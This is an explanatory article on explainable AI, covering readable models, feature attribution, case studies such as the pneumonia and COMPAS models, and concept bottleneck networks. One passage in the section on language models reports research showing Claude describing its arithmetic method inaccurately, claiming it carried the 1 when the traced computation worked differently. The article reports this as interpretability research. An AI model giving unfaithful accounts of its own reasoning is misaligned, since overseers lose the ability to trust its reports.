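# Explainable AI Methods: Transparent Models, Feature Importance, and Their Limits with Language Models

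## What it means to explain a model's decision

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods for telling people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Such a model is a rule for turning inputs into an output, which a computer finds by fitting it to past examples instead of a programmer writing it, as in ordinary software. The inputs are called features, and might include an applicant's income or a pixel in a photograph. Researchers explain outputs in two main ways. Some build models whose workings a person can read. Others use a separate method to score how much each feature mattered in a model that nobody can read.

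When a bank turns down a loan applicant based on a model's score, the applicant wants to know what to change before applying again. The model's developer wants to know whether the refusal came from a bug. An auditor, who may never open this applicant's file, wants to know whether the model treats people fairly. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) describes two more people in a similar case. A loan officer has to justify one recommendation, and may benefit most from seeing similar earlier applicants who got the same decision. A bank executive cares about the model's behaviour across all customers, and might prefer a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the complex one closely enough to read in its place.

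An explanation that helps one person can be useless to another. *Creation of User Friendly Datasets* (2019) gives the example of a bank that refused someone a loan because their profile was similar to that of another person it had refused. An AI scientist can use that explanation to check that the model behaves consistently, but the applicant learns nothing from it about how to get a loan.

Besides ordinary bugs, a developer has to worry that a model is right for a bad reason. The *Introduction* to Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* compares such models to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was watching the questioner's face and posture to know when to stop tapping its hoof. One image classifier told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. A model for detecting whales relied on quirks of the audio files instead of the sounds in them. Neither flaw lowered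 the model's accuracy on its test data, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed both.

### Readable models, black boxes and kinds of explanation

A transparent model, also called interpretable or glass-box, is one whose full decision rule a person can read and follow. A standard example is a small decision tree, a short series of yes/no questions ending in an answer. A black box is a model whose rule is either too large or tangled for a person to follow or kept secret by its owner. Publishing a secret rule would make the model transparent only if the rule is simple enough to follow.

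The output of a black-box model is usually explained post hoc, by a separate method applied after training. Many of these methods need no access to the model's internals. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, notes that it is often enough to choose some inputs, feed them to the model and observe the outputs.

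Explanations also differ in scope. The bank executive wanted a global explanation, which describes the model's behaviour over all cases, but the applicant needs a local one, which describes a single output. A transparent model provides both, since anyone who has the rule can also apply it to one applicant's details.

The boundary between interpretable models and post-hoc methods is not firm. Molnar's *Methods Overview* chapter gives the example of logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes/no outcomes that textbooks usually count as readable. Its coefficients need processing after training before they mean much to a reader, and that processing looks a lot like a post-hoc method. Size also matters, because a person can read any one coefficient in a regression with hundreds of features but can't hold the whole model in mind. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for very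 short decision trees and very sparse regressions, if for any model at all.

### A loan model small enough to check by hand

The following model is invented, and it fits on one line. It concerns three yes/no features, each counting as 1 for yes and 0 for no. J stands for a steady job, D for low debt and S for savings. The score is

score = 40 + 20J + 10D + 30JD

and the bank grants the loan at 70 or more. S does not appear in the formula. The bank has the information on file, but the model never reads it.

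J and D are independent, and each is true of half the applicants, so each combination of the two covers a quarter of them. S always equals J, so everyone with a steady job has savings and nobody else does.

| Steady job (J) | Low debt (D) | Savings (S) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 40 | refused |
| yes | no | yes | 60 | refused |
| no | yes | no | 50 | refused |
| yes | yes | yes | 100 | granted |

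The average score is 62.5, and one applicant in four gets a loan.

The last term of the formula, 30JD, is an interaction, meaning a joint effect of features that is not the sum of their separate effects. It adds 30 points only when the applicant has both a steady job and low debt. A steady job is therefore worth 20 points to someone with high debt and 50 points to someone with low debt. Neither number is the single correct value of a steady job, so a method that gives each feature one number must somehow divide the shared 30 points between the two features.

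Because the rule is readable, the questions from the bank have direct answers. An applicant with low debt and no steady job scores 50, and would score 100 with a steady job. An applicant with neither would have to change both. An auditor can see that nobody without a steady job gets a loan, however little they owe, and can then ask which groups that excludes. A developer can check whether the 30-point bonus is intentional.

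### A convincing reason and a true one

If the bank told the applicant with low debt and no steady job, "We refused you because you have no savings," the explanation would be false. Changing S from 0 to 1 for this applicant, with everything else fixed, leaves the score at 50. The explanation is plausible because lenders do care about savings, and in the bank's records half of the applicants with savings got a loan while none of those without savings did. An applicant who believed it could save for a year and be refused again.

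*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. The savings reason is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this combination possibly the worst case when a decision has legal consequences. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason for it, and assumes the model based its prediction on that reason.

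Phillips and colleagues similarly separate two requirements. An explanation should be "meaningful", so that the person receiving it understands it, and it should have "explanation accuracy", so that it correctly reflects how the system produced the output. They also distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy. Even if the bank was right to refuse this applicant, who might well have defaulted, the reason it gave would still be false.

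The bank could not have found the mistake from its records, because no past applicant had savings without a steady job. A model that used S in place of J would have given every past applicant the same score. To tell the two models apart, someone has to look at the formula or test a kind of applicant the bank has never seen.

People also can't spot an unfaithful explanation by looking at it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that someone who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against counting an explanation as faithful because it helps people do their work. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what the model relied on, but in fact highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking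 highlights and make better decisions as a result, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answers.

Faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation is shorter than the process it describes, so it leaves things out, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect that a determined critic will always find some input on which it goes wrong. They prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or set of inputs. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that an explanation usually has to be faithful to be useful, but that faithfulness is rarely enough, since a correct explanation can still be too coarse to help. They make an exception for users who only want to know whether to rely on a particular output.

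It therefore makes sense to try explanation methods first on a model whose rule is already known. Different attribution methods, which score each feature's contribution to an output, often disagree about the same model, and with a black box there is no known rule to check them against. *XAI-Units* (Lee, 2025) takes this approach with a benchmark of artificial models, each built to show one kind of behaviour, such as an interaction between features or two effects that cancel out. The loan model allows the same kind of check. If a method attributes part of the decision to savings, it has described a pattern among the applicants rather than the model's rule. A method that correctly explains a one-line formula may still fail on a larger model, so failures here are more informative than successes.

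### Neural networks and language models

Most models that people cannot read are neural networks. A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple non-linear function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. During training, the computer compares the network's outputs with the desired ones and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It finds the direction of each adjustment from a gradient, which measures how fast one quantity changes when another changes slightly.

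The same calculation, applied to the inputs, measures how sensitive the output is to each feature. Even the loan model has a gradient if J can take any value between 0 and 1. The score then rises with J at a rate of 20 + 30D, which is 20 for an applicant with high debt and 50 for one with low debt.

A single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, and *Methods Overview* says a person has no chance of following them. Full access to the network doesn't solve this, because a printout of every weight would be a perfectly faithful account of the model but no loan applicant could use it.

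A large language model is a neural network that processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Most current language models rely on attention, a mechanism that computes, at each position in the text, how much information to draw from each of the other tokens available. Many models also write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer. An AI agent is a language model that developers have connected to tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, and allowed to choose each step based on the results of the last one. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of states, actions and observations in one run.

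Language models and agents make it harder to decide what to explain. The loan model produces one number, but a language model's reply may result from several hundred token choices, each depending on the ones before, and an agent may take dozens of actions before anyone looks at the result.

Language models can also give reasons for their own answers, and these too can be plausible without being faithful. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers traced the computation inside Claude, the company's language model, as it added 36 and 59. Two paths ran in parallel. One roughly estimated the sum while the other worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school, carrying the 1, which was a convincing explanation but didn't match the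 computation they had traced.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the arithmetic some other way. The evidence is limited because, even on short prompts, the tracing method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and the tools may have introduced patterns of their own. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues more broadly that research on language models has put too much weight on whether explanations persuade and too little on whether they are true.

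### From expert systems to XAI

The idea of explainable AI is older than the term, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces it to a 1958 proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy. In the 1970s, researchers put it into practice in expert systems, programs that drew conclusions from rules written by hand. One of them, MYCIN, advised physicians on infections. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter on its history, its explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe added a command that displayed the rule the program was working on, and the team then realised that the same rule in plain English would show a physician why the program had just asked a question. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues expected experts to accept such a program more readily if it could explain its actions.

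These explanations were traces of the program's own steps, so they were faithful. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, judge that they still fell short, because a summary of a system's inner workings is not enough alone for users to understand it as they need to, and because the systems handled real-world complexity poorly. Machine learning then produced models that performed better but had no readable rules. The abbreviation XAI dates from 2004, but it caught on only after DARPA, the US military's research agency, took up the subject. In August 2016, Gunning presented the agency's plans to prospective research teams in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. Work began in May 2017, with eleven teams building explainable systems and a twelfth studying the psychology of explanation. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed the program as it ended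 in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), two widely used methods for dividing one prediction among its features, came out in the same period.

Since then, researchers have produced new methods faster than they have agreed on what the methods should achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024; its answers matched their own in 88% of a small sample. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanation was meant to accomplish. More than half reported some test of faithfulness, but these tests measure different things and can give contradictory results. The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, a small group that may have been favourably disposed towards explanation methods.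 Three-quarters had found the methods at least moderately helpful. Nearly a quarter had either not evaluated whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

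## Models simple enough to read

How useful a transparent model's rule is depends on the model's type and size, and on what the reader wants to use the rule for.

### Linear models and point scores

A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, its weight, and adds the products to a constant. The reader sees one weight per feature. It gives the change in the output when that feature goes up by one and the others stay the same. The loan model is not linear, because a steady job is worth more to an applicant with low debt. The closest linear formula using J and D is

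score = 32.5 + 35J + 25D

This splits the 30-point bonus evenly, adding 15 points to each weight. In the earlier table's order, its scores are 32.5, 67.5, 57.5 and 92.5, so it is off by 7.5 points for every applicant. It still makes the same four decisions, since only the last score reaches 70.

Logistic regression uses the same kind of sum for yes/no outcomes. The sum, z, is the log-odds of a yes, and the probability of a yes is 1/(1 + e^−z). A sum of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and each increase of 1 in the sum multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

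A point score is a linear model with a few small whole-number weights, which a person can add up without a calculator. Physicians have written hundreds of them by hand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows one that a computer program produced to predict whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. It gives up to two points for the number of prior arrests, one for a prior arrest under a local ordinance and one for release between the ages of 18 and 24. It subtracts one for release at 40 or older. A total of 0 means a risk of 26.9%, 1 means 50% and 2 means 73.1%. Rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression tends to make it less accurate, so the program instead chooses weights from the whole numbers between −10 and 10, with a penalty for each feature it includes.

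### Decision trees and rule lists

Each path through a decision tree ends in a leaf, which holds the answer. The loan decision needs two questions and three leaves. Applicants without a steady job are refused, and those with one get the loan only if their debt is low. The reader can see which questions decided a case and which features played no part.

Standard programs grow trees greedily. They pick the question that best separates the outcomes, repeat this within each branch, and never go back to change an earlier choice. Rudin warns that such a tree might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. The alternative is to search for the tree that minimises

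share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the tree

where λ is the price of making the tree one unit larger. With λ = 0.01, each addition has to remove at least one percentage point of error.

A rule list is a sequence of if-then rules in which the first rule that fits a case decides it. The loan model needs only one rule, which grants the loan if the applicant has a steady job and low debt and otherwise refuses it. In a longer list, the fourth rule applies only to cases that the first three did not fit, so readers cannot interpret it without reading those three.

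*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) describes CORELS, a program that finds the best rule list for its training data and proves that no better one exists, given a fixed set of conditions to choose from. It builds lists one rule at a time. Adding rules to a partial list can't fix its errors, because later rules apply only to cases that earlier rules left undecided. If those errors plus the penalty for the list's rules already exceed the total for the best complete list so far, CORELS discards the partial list and every list that begins with it. The search can still be slow. On records of New York police stops, with 46 conditions available, it took 0.6 seconds when a high penalty per rule (λ) kept the best list to two rules, but nearly half an hour when a lower λ allowed six to ten.

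### Generalized additive models

A generalized additive model (GAM) gives each feature a curve instead of a single weight, so that risk can stay flat until age 50, for example, and then climb. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, use a version that also has terms for pairs of features:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, and g is a fixed conversion, such as from a probability to log-odds. β₀ is a baseline, each fⱼ is the curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ is the interaction between two features. The reader sees a graph for every feature and a heat map for every pair. Each fⱼ and fᵢⱼ averages zero over the training data, so a positive value raises the prediction relative to the baseline and a negative one lowers it.

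The loan model fits this form exactly, without any conversion. The baseline is the average score, 62.5. Having a steady job adds 17.5 points and not having one subtracts 17.5. Low debt adds 12.5 and high debt subtracts 12.5. The pair term adds 7.5 for applicants who have both a steady job and low debt, or neither, and subtracts 7.5 for those who have only one. An applicant with both therefore scores 62.5 + 17.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 = 100.

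The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a popular program for learning such a model. It starts from a constant prediction and measures the errors. It fits a very small tree to those errors using only one feature, and adds a fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. It does the same for the next feature, and cycles through all of them many times. Because each tree uses a single feature, the trees for age add up to one stepped curve for age. The program then searches the remaining errors for pairs of features that matter jointly and keeps the strongest pairs. It repeats the training on random resamples of the data and averages the results, which smooths the curves and shows how uncertain each part is.

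### Three meanings of "readable"

Lipton (2016) points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people mean at least three things when they call a model readable. They may mean that a person could work through the whole calculation by hand in a reasonable time, or that each part, such as a weight or a question in a tree, makes sense. They may also mean that the training procedure is understood well enough to prove, for instance, that it always reaches a single solution. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) sets the limit for calculation by hand at a regression on two variables or a tree with four leaves, which is smaller than most models in use.

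A decision tree with 1,000 leaves contains 999 questions, too many for an auditor to keep in mind. If the tree is balanced, though, each case passes through only about ten of them, so a refused applicant could check the path that led to the refusal. Each question is clear by itself, but the effect of its answer depends on the questions above it. The training procedure is easy to describe, but a small change in the training data can produce a completely different tree.

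A linear model with 500 correlated features is harder to calculate by hand, since every prediction takes 500 multiplications. Its weights are also less meaningful than they appear. In the bank's records S always equals J, so 35J, 35S and 50J − 15S all give the same scores, yet the last seems to penalise saving. In Lipton's medical example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The linear model does best on training, because the standard procedure is proven to reach a unique solution as long as no feature duplicates a combination of the others.

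Lipton concludes that no type of model is readable by nature. A long rule list or a deep tree could be harder to understand than a small neural network.

### Asthma and the pneumonia model

Being able to inspect each part of a model can matter even when nobody could work through the whole model. In the mid-1990s, researchers in a large US project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers judged them too risky to use on real patients and chose logistic regression.

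Another system in the project, which learned readable rules, had learned one that linked asthma to a lower risk of death among pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit could have sent asthma patients home without the care they needed.

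Caruana and colleagues are sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. The project's researchers could have corrected it, for example by removing the asthma feature and retraining. The greater worry was that the networks might have learned other such patterns that nobody could see. If pregnant women also received more aggressive care, a network might have recommended sending them home too.

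Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with additive models. The dataset covered 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% had died, and 46 features, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and X-ray findings. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, using 3,956 features and training data from nearly 200,000 patients. They scored the models by AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who had the outcome than to a random patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The random forest and boosted trees in the table are black boxes that combine many trees.

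| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive model with pairs ranked first on pneumonia and nearly tied for first on readmission, but the comparison did not include a neural network. The neural network from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression on the same pneumonia data by about 0.02, so the additive model came close to it but may not have surpassed it.

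The additive model also learned that asthma lowers risk, but the pattern appears in its own graph. An expert can delete the graph, which makes asthma neutral, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Redrawing it requires medical judgement about how much asthma should raise the risk, because the data mostly describe asthma patients who had intensive care.

In other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients had earlier or more aggressive treatment too. The heart-rate graph looked odd because the data contained no rates between 40 and 120. Whoever recorded the data had apparently entered every normal rate as 0.

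A doctor can also add up the terms for one patient. The baseline log-odds are about −2.2, which is a risk of 10%. Being over 85 adds roughly 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds about 1. If every other term is neutral, the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30%.

The readmission model has more than 4,000 terms, so the researchers sorted them by how much each one raised or lowered a particular patient's risk. Usually fewer than 100 were relevant to that patient. The researchers warn against interpreting the curves as causal, since adding or removing a feature and retraining the model would change the curves of features correlated with it.

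### A short rule list against a commercial score

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether someone will reoffend. It uses more than 130 factors, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. Angelino and colleagues compared it with CORELS on 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida, who received COMPAS scores in 2013 and 2014. They trained and tested CORELS ten times, each time holding back a different tenth of the data. In most rounds it produced this list or a very similar one:

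1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

The rule lists were right for 66.5% of people on average and COMPAS for 66.0%. This difference is much smaller than the standard deviation between rounds, which was almost two percentage points for each. None of eight other algorithms, including random forests, did better by a statistically significant margin. Predicting that no one would face a new charge would have been right for 54% of people.

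The comparison favours CORELS in two ways. COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, which discards the finer grading. CORELS also trained on people from the county used for the test. Even so, COMPAS's secret formula and long questionnaire brought no visible gain in accuracy, and both methods were wrong for about one person in three.

Both also wrongly flagged black people more often than white people. The rule list doesn't use race, so its few conditions suggest where the disparity comes from. Black people in the data tended to be younger and to have longer records, with an average of 4.4 crimes compared with 2.6 for white people. Being readable doesn't make the list fair, but it lets critics challenge specific conditions.

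### The argument for transparent models in high-stakes decisions

Rudin, who also worked on CORELS, argues that in high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use transparent models instead. The argument rests on five premises:

1. An explanation of a black box cannot match the model everywhere.
2. Black boxes lead to mistakes when people use them.
3. Transparent models are usually as accurate, at least on structured data with meaningful features.
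4. This is because many different models fit such data about equally well, and some of them are simple.
5. Finding a simple one takes effort, but the effort is worth it when the stakes are high.

**Faithfulness.** Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be an equivalent model, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. It can also produce the same outputs as the model for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model with race as a feature to COMPAS scores and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

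This objection is strong against surrogate models that stand in for the whole black box, but weaker against narrower explanations, which can be incomplete without being false. For example, "Having savings would not have changed your score" is true of the loan model, and would also be true of a black box that gave the same scores.

**Mistakes in use.** COMPAS scores don't depend on how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could see the formula would know to consider the crime separately. Long questionnaires also lead to data entry errors. If staff mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of 130-question forms will contain at least one mistake. These problems come from secrecy and manual data entry, so even a complicated model could avoid much of them if its list of features were published and its data came from electronic records.

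**Accuracy.** Some of Rudin's evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Interpretable results helped the team correct the data and some false assumptions, which improved accuracy more than any change of algorithm. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition that asked for black boxes with explanations, transparent models performed as well as the black boxes.

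In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 real tabular datasets. The choice of method mattered a great deal for predicting numbers. EBMs ranked first, followed by a group that included symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, while plain linear models were near the bottom. For yes/no outcomes, EBMs had a slight lead and the results of most other methods overlapped. They compared these methods only with each other, so their results do not show how their accuracy compares with that of black boxes. They do cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues, centred on additive models, as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and readability.

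The premise therefore has good support for additive models, but less for models short enough to work through by hand. In the readmission data, the additive model with pairs was as accurate as boosted trees, but it had thousands of terms, and logistic regression scored 0.03 lower. A bank or hospital may be able to make every part of its model understandable without losing accuracy, yet nobody may be able to understand the model as a whole. The reoffending data are more favourable to short models, perhaps because the outcome is so hard to predict that added complexity improves accuracy little.

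**Many good models.** A Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy is within some small margin of the best. In the loan example, the original formula, the linear formula and the single rule requiring a steady job and low debt are equally accurate. Rudin argues that limited data often allow a large and varied Rashomon set, and that a large set probably contains a simple model. This argument does not guarantee a simple, accurate model for any particular dataset. One sign of a large set is that very different algorithms perform about equally well, as they did on the reoffending data.

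Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, see this as an opportunity, because a developer can pick the accurate model that is also simple or fair. The choice also affects how an applicant can qualify for a loan. In the bank's records, a rule that requires savings and low debt is as accurate and as short as one that requires a steady job and low debt. An applicant with low debt but no job or savings could qualify under the first rule by saving, but would have to find steady work to qualify under the second. Equally accurate models can also disagree about which features are important.

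Finding the best simple model is computationally hard in the worst case, and Billa and colleagues found that methods that search for sparse models took significantly longer to train. But Vidal and Ferry report that better algorithms and hardware have made solvers for one major class of these problems between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s. They also report that one 2026 method for sparse linear regression handles up to 100,000 features. Developers also need expertise in the subject to decide what counts as readable, and companies may see little profit in a model that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate transparent model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report the accuracy of transparent alternatives.

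The argument is weakest for images and text. A single pixel means almost nothing, so a short rule about pixels wouldn't explain anything. For images, Rudin proposes a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, called prototypes, and adds up the weighted similarities to reach its answer. It might identify a sparrow because the head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Rudin reports about the same accuracy as the original networks without prototypes. People can read the final sum, which is part of the model's real computation, but not the ordinary network layers that compute the similarities.

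Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, prefer transparent models where feasible, but acknowledge that large language models have no known form that is readable by design. Post-hoc methods are therefore often the only tools available for these models. Researchers are trying to change this with concept bottlenecks, which make a network represent its input as named concepts before producing an output, and with language models built from more readable parts.

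### How people use clear models

A transparent model helps with a decision only if the decision-maker uses it well. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and participants saw either its weights or a black box. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

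In the first experiment, people who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its predictions any more closely than people with the eight-feature black box, although following them would have helped. On typical apartments, everyone with a model did better than people without one, but worse than the model alone.

The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. It added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same results. On typical apartments in both experiments, people performed worst with the eight-feature model when its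 weights were visible, which suggests that the extra numbers overwhelmed them.

The last two experiments support that explanation. In the third, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those with visible weights then corrected its mistakes as well as anyone else. In the fourth, the disadvantage returned but essentially disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimate first, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them.

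The participants were members of the public using one linear model for one task, and doctors or loan officers might behave differently. Being able to read the model did help the researchers, who designed the unusual apartments after seeing from its weights that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. The pneumonia project also found the asthma problem by studying a readable model, before anyone used it to treat patients. In both cases, the people who found the flaw had time to examine the model itself, while the participants who missed the bathroom flaw were trying to price an apartment.

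## Neural networks and language models built to be readable

Single pixels mean little to a reader, so a concept bottleneck model, a type of neural network, first turns its input into named concepts and then predicts the answer from them. For a photo of a bird, the concepts might be "yellow bill" and "black wings". Readers can see the concepts and how they lead to a species, but they can't follow how the network gets from pixels to concepts.

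### From pixels to concepts to an answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divide the network into two parts. One part, g, takes the input x and gives a score for each concept. The other part, f, sees only those scores and produces the answer, so the prediction is f(g(x)). The developers need training examples that come with both the right answer, y, and the right value of each concept, cⱼ. Training then minimises the sum of two losses, which measure how wrong the network is:

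loss on the answer, f(g(x)) against y + λ × loss on the concepts, each gⱼ(x) against cⱼ

The number λ sets how much weight the concepts get in training. If λ is 0, training produces an ordinary network whose middle layer may not mean anything to a person.

Suppose a very small model has to tell crows from blackbirds using two concepts, each scored from 0 to 1. These weights are invented:

crow = 2 × black wings − 2 × yellow bill

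blackbird = black wings + 2 × yellow bill

In one photo of a blackbird, the bill is in shadow. The network scores black wings at 1 and yellow bill at 0.1, which gives crow a total of 1.8 and blackbird 1.2, so the model wrongly predicts crow. A birdwatcher who can make out the bill changes the yellow-bill score to 1. Crow then drops to 0 and blackbird rises to 3, so the model predicts blackbird. The birdwatcher can correct the prediction without retraining the model or knowing the species.

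Koh and colleagues tested the idea on 11,788 photos of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. They trained g and f in three ways. For joint training, they used the combined loss above. For independent training, they trained f on the true concepts, without g. For sequential training, they trained g first and then trained f on g's scores.

| Model | Species wrong | Concepts wrong |
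|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |

The concepts made the model somewhat less accurate on birds, but not on a second task, grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays using ten concepts such as bone spurs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the typical error was 0.418 for the joint bottleneck and 0.441 for the ordinary network. Correcting two concepts reduced the error to about 0.3. The researchers made these corrections automatically, using values recorded by radiologists, so the test doesn't show how well a radiologist would do working with the model.

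The bottleneck also made the model less dependent on backgrounds. When the researchers gave each species its own kind of background in training and then switched the backgrounds in testing, the ordinary network misidentified 62.7% of birds and the joint bottleneck misidentified 48.2%. Many species share a concept such as black wings, so the concept appeared against many backgrounds in training, and the bottleneck model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

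### Concepts that carry hidden information

One of the X-ray models, trained with a very low λ of 0.01, got slightly worse when the researchers replaced its concept scores with the true values. Its scores no longer closely matched the concepts they were named after. This is a sign of leakage, in which concept scores carry information beyond the named concepts.

Leakage happens easily when the scores can take any value between 0 and 1. The bird model might give 0.91 for black wings when the photo shows a forest and 0.97 when it shows a field. A person would read both as "yes", but f could use the difference to predict the species from the background. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes a test in which a model must classify handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts. The concept scores can still help classify digits that neither concept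 describes, because they preserve some of the structure of the original image.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 reduces leakage but does not eliminate it. According to *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), a modest number of random, meaningless yes/no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about simple images. Making the concepts uncorrelated does not fully prevent leakage either, because one score can still encode several things.

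The training labels can make matters worse. In the bird dataset, researchers usually assign concepts to a whole species instead of checking each photo. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) notes that some photos therefore have labels for features that aren't visible, for example because the bird is facing away. A network can only predict a hidden striped chest from something else, perhaps by first recognising the species. The explanation would then be backwards, because the network would have inferred the concept from the species.

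One remedy is independent training, in which f learns only from true concepts and so never learns to use hidden signals in the scores. On the bird photos, however, it raised the error rate from 19.9% to 24.0%. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalizes leakage directly in the training loss and uses a more flexible final layer. The paper reports the best balance of accuracy, concept detection and low leakage among the methods it compared.

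Experts' lists of concepts can leave out what a task requires, so researchers at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan took concepts from a network that had already learned the task. MIT News described the method in *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* in March 2026. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large set. A language model that can process images then named each feature and marked which training images contained it. The team trained a concept layer on those labels and limited it to five concepts per prediction, which keeps explanations short and leaves less room for leakage.

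This method was more accurate than the other concept bottlenecks in the comparison, on tasks that included bird species and skin lesions, but less accurate than ordinary black boxes. The team's paper, *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), also reports that bottlenecks trained on random words scored far above chance. High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest. The paper adds that there is still no systematic way to check whether a network has learned a concept as intended, because the part that predicts concepts is a black box.

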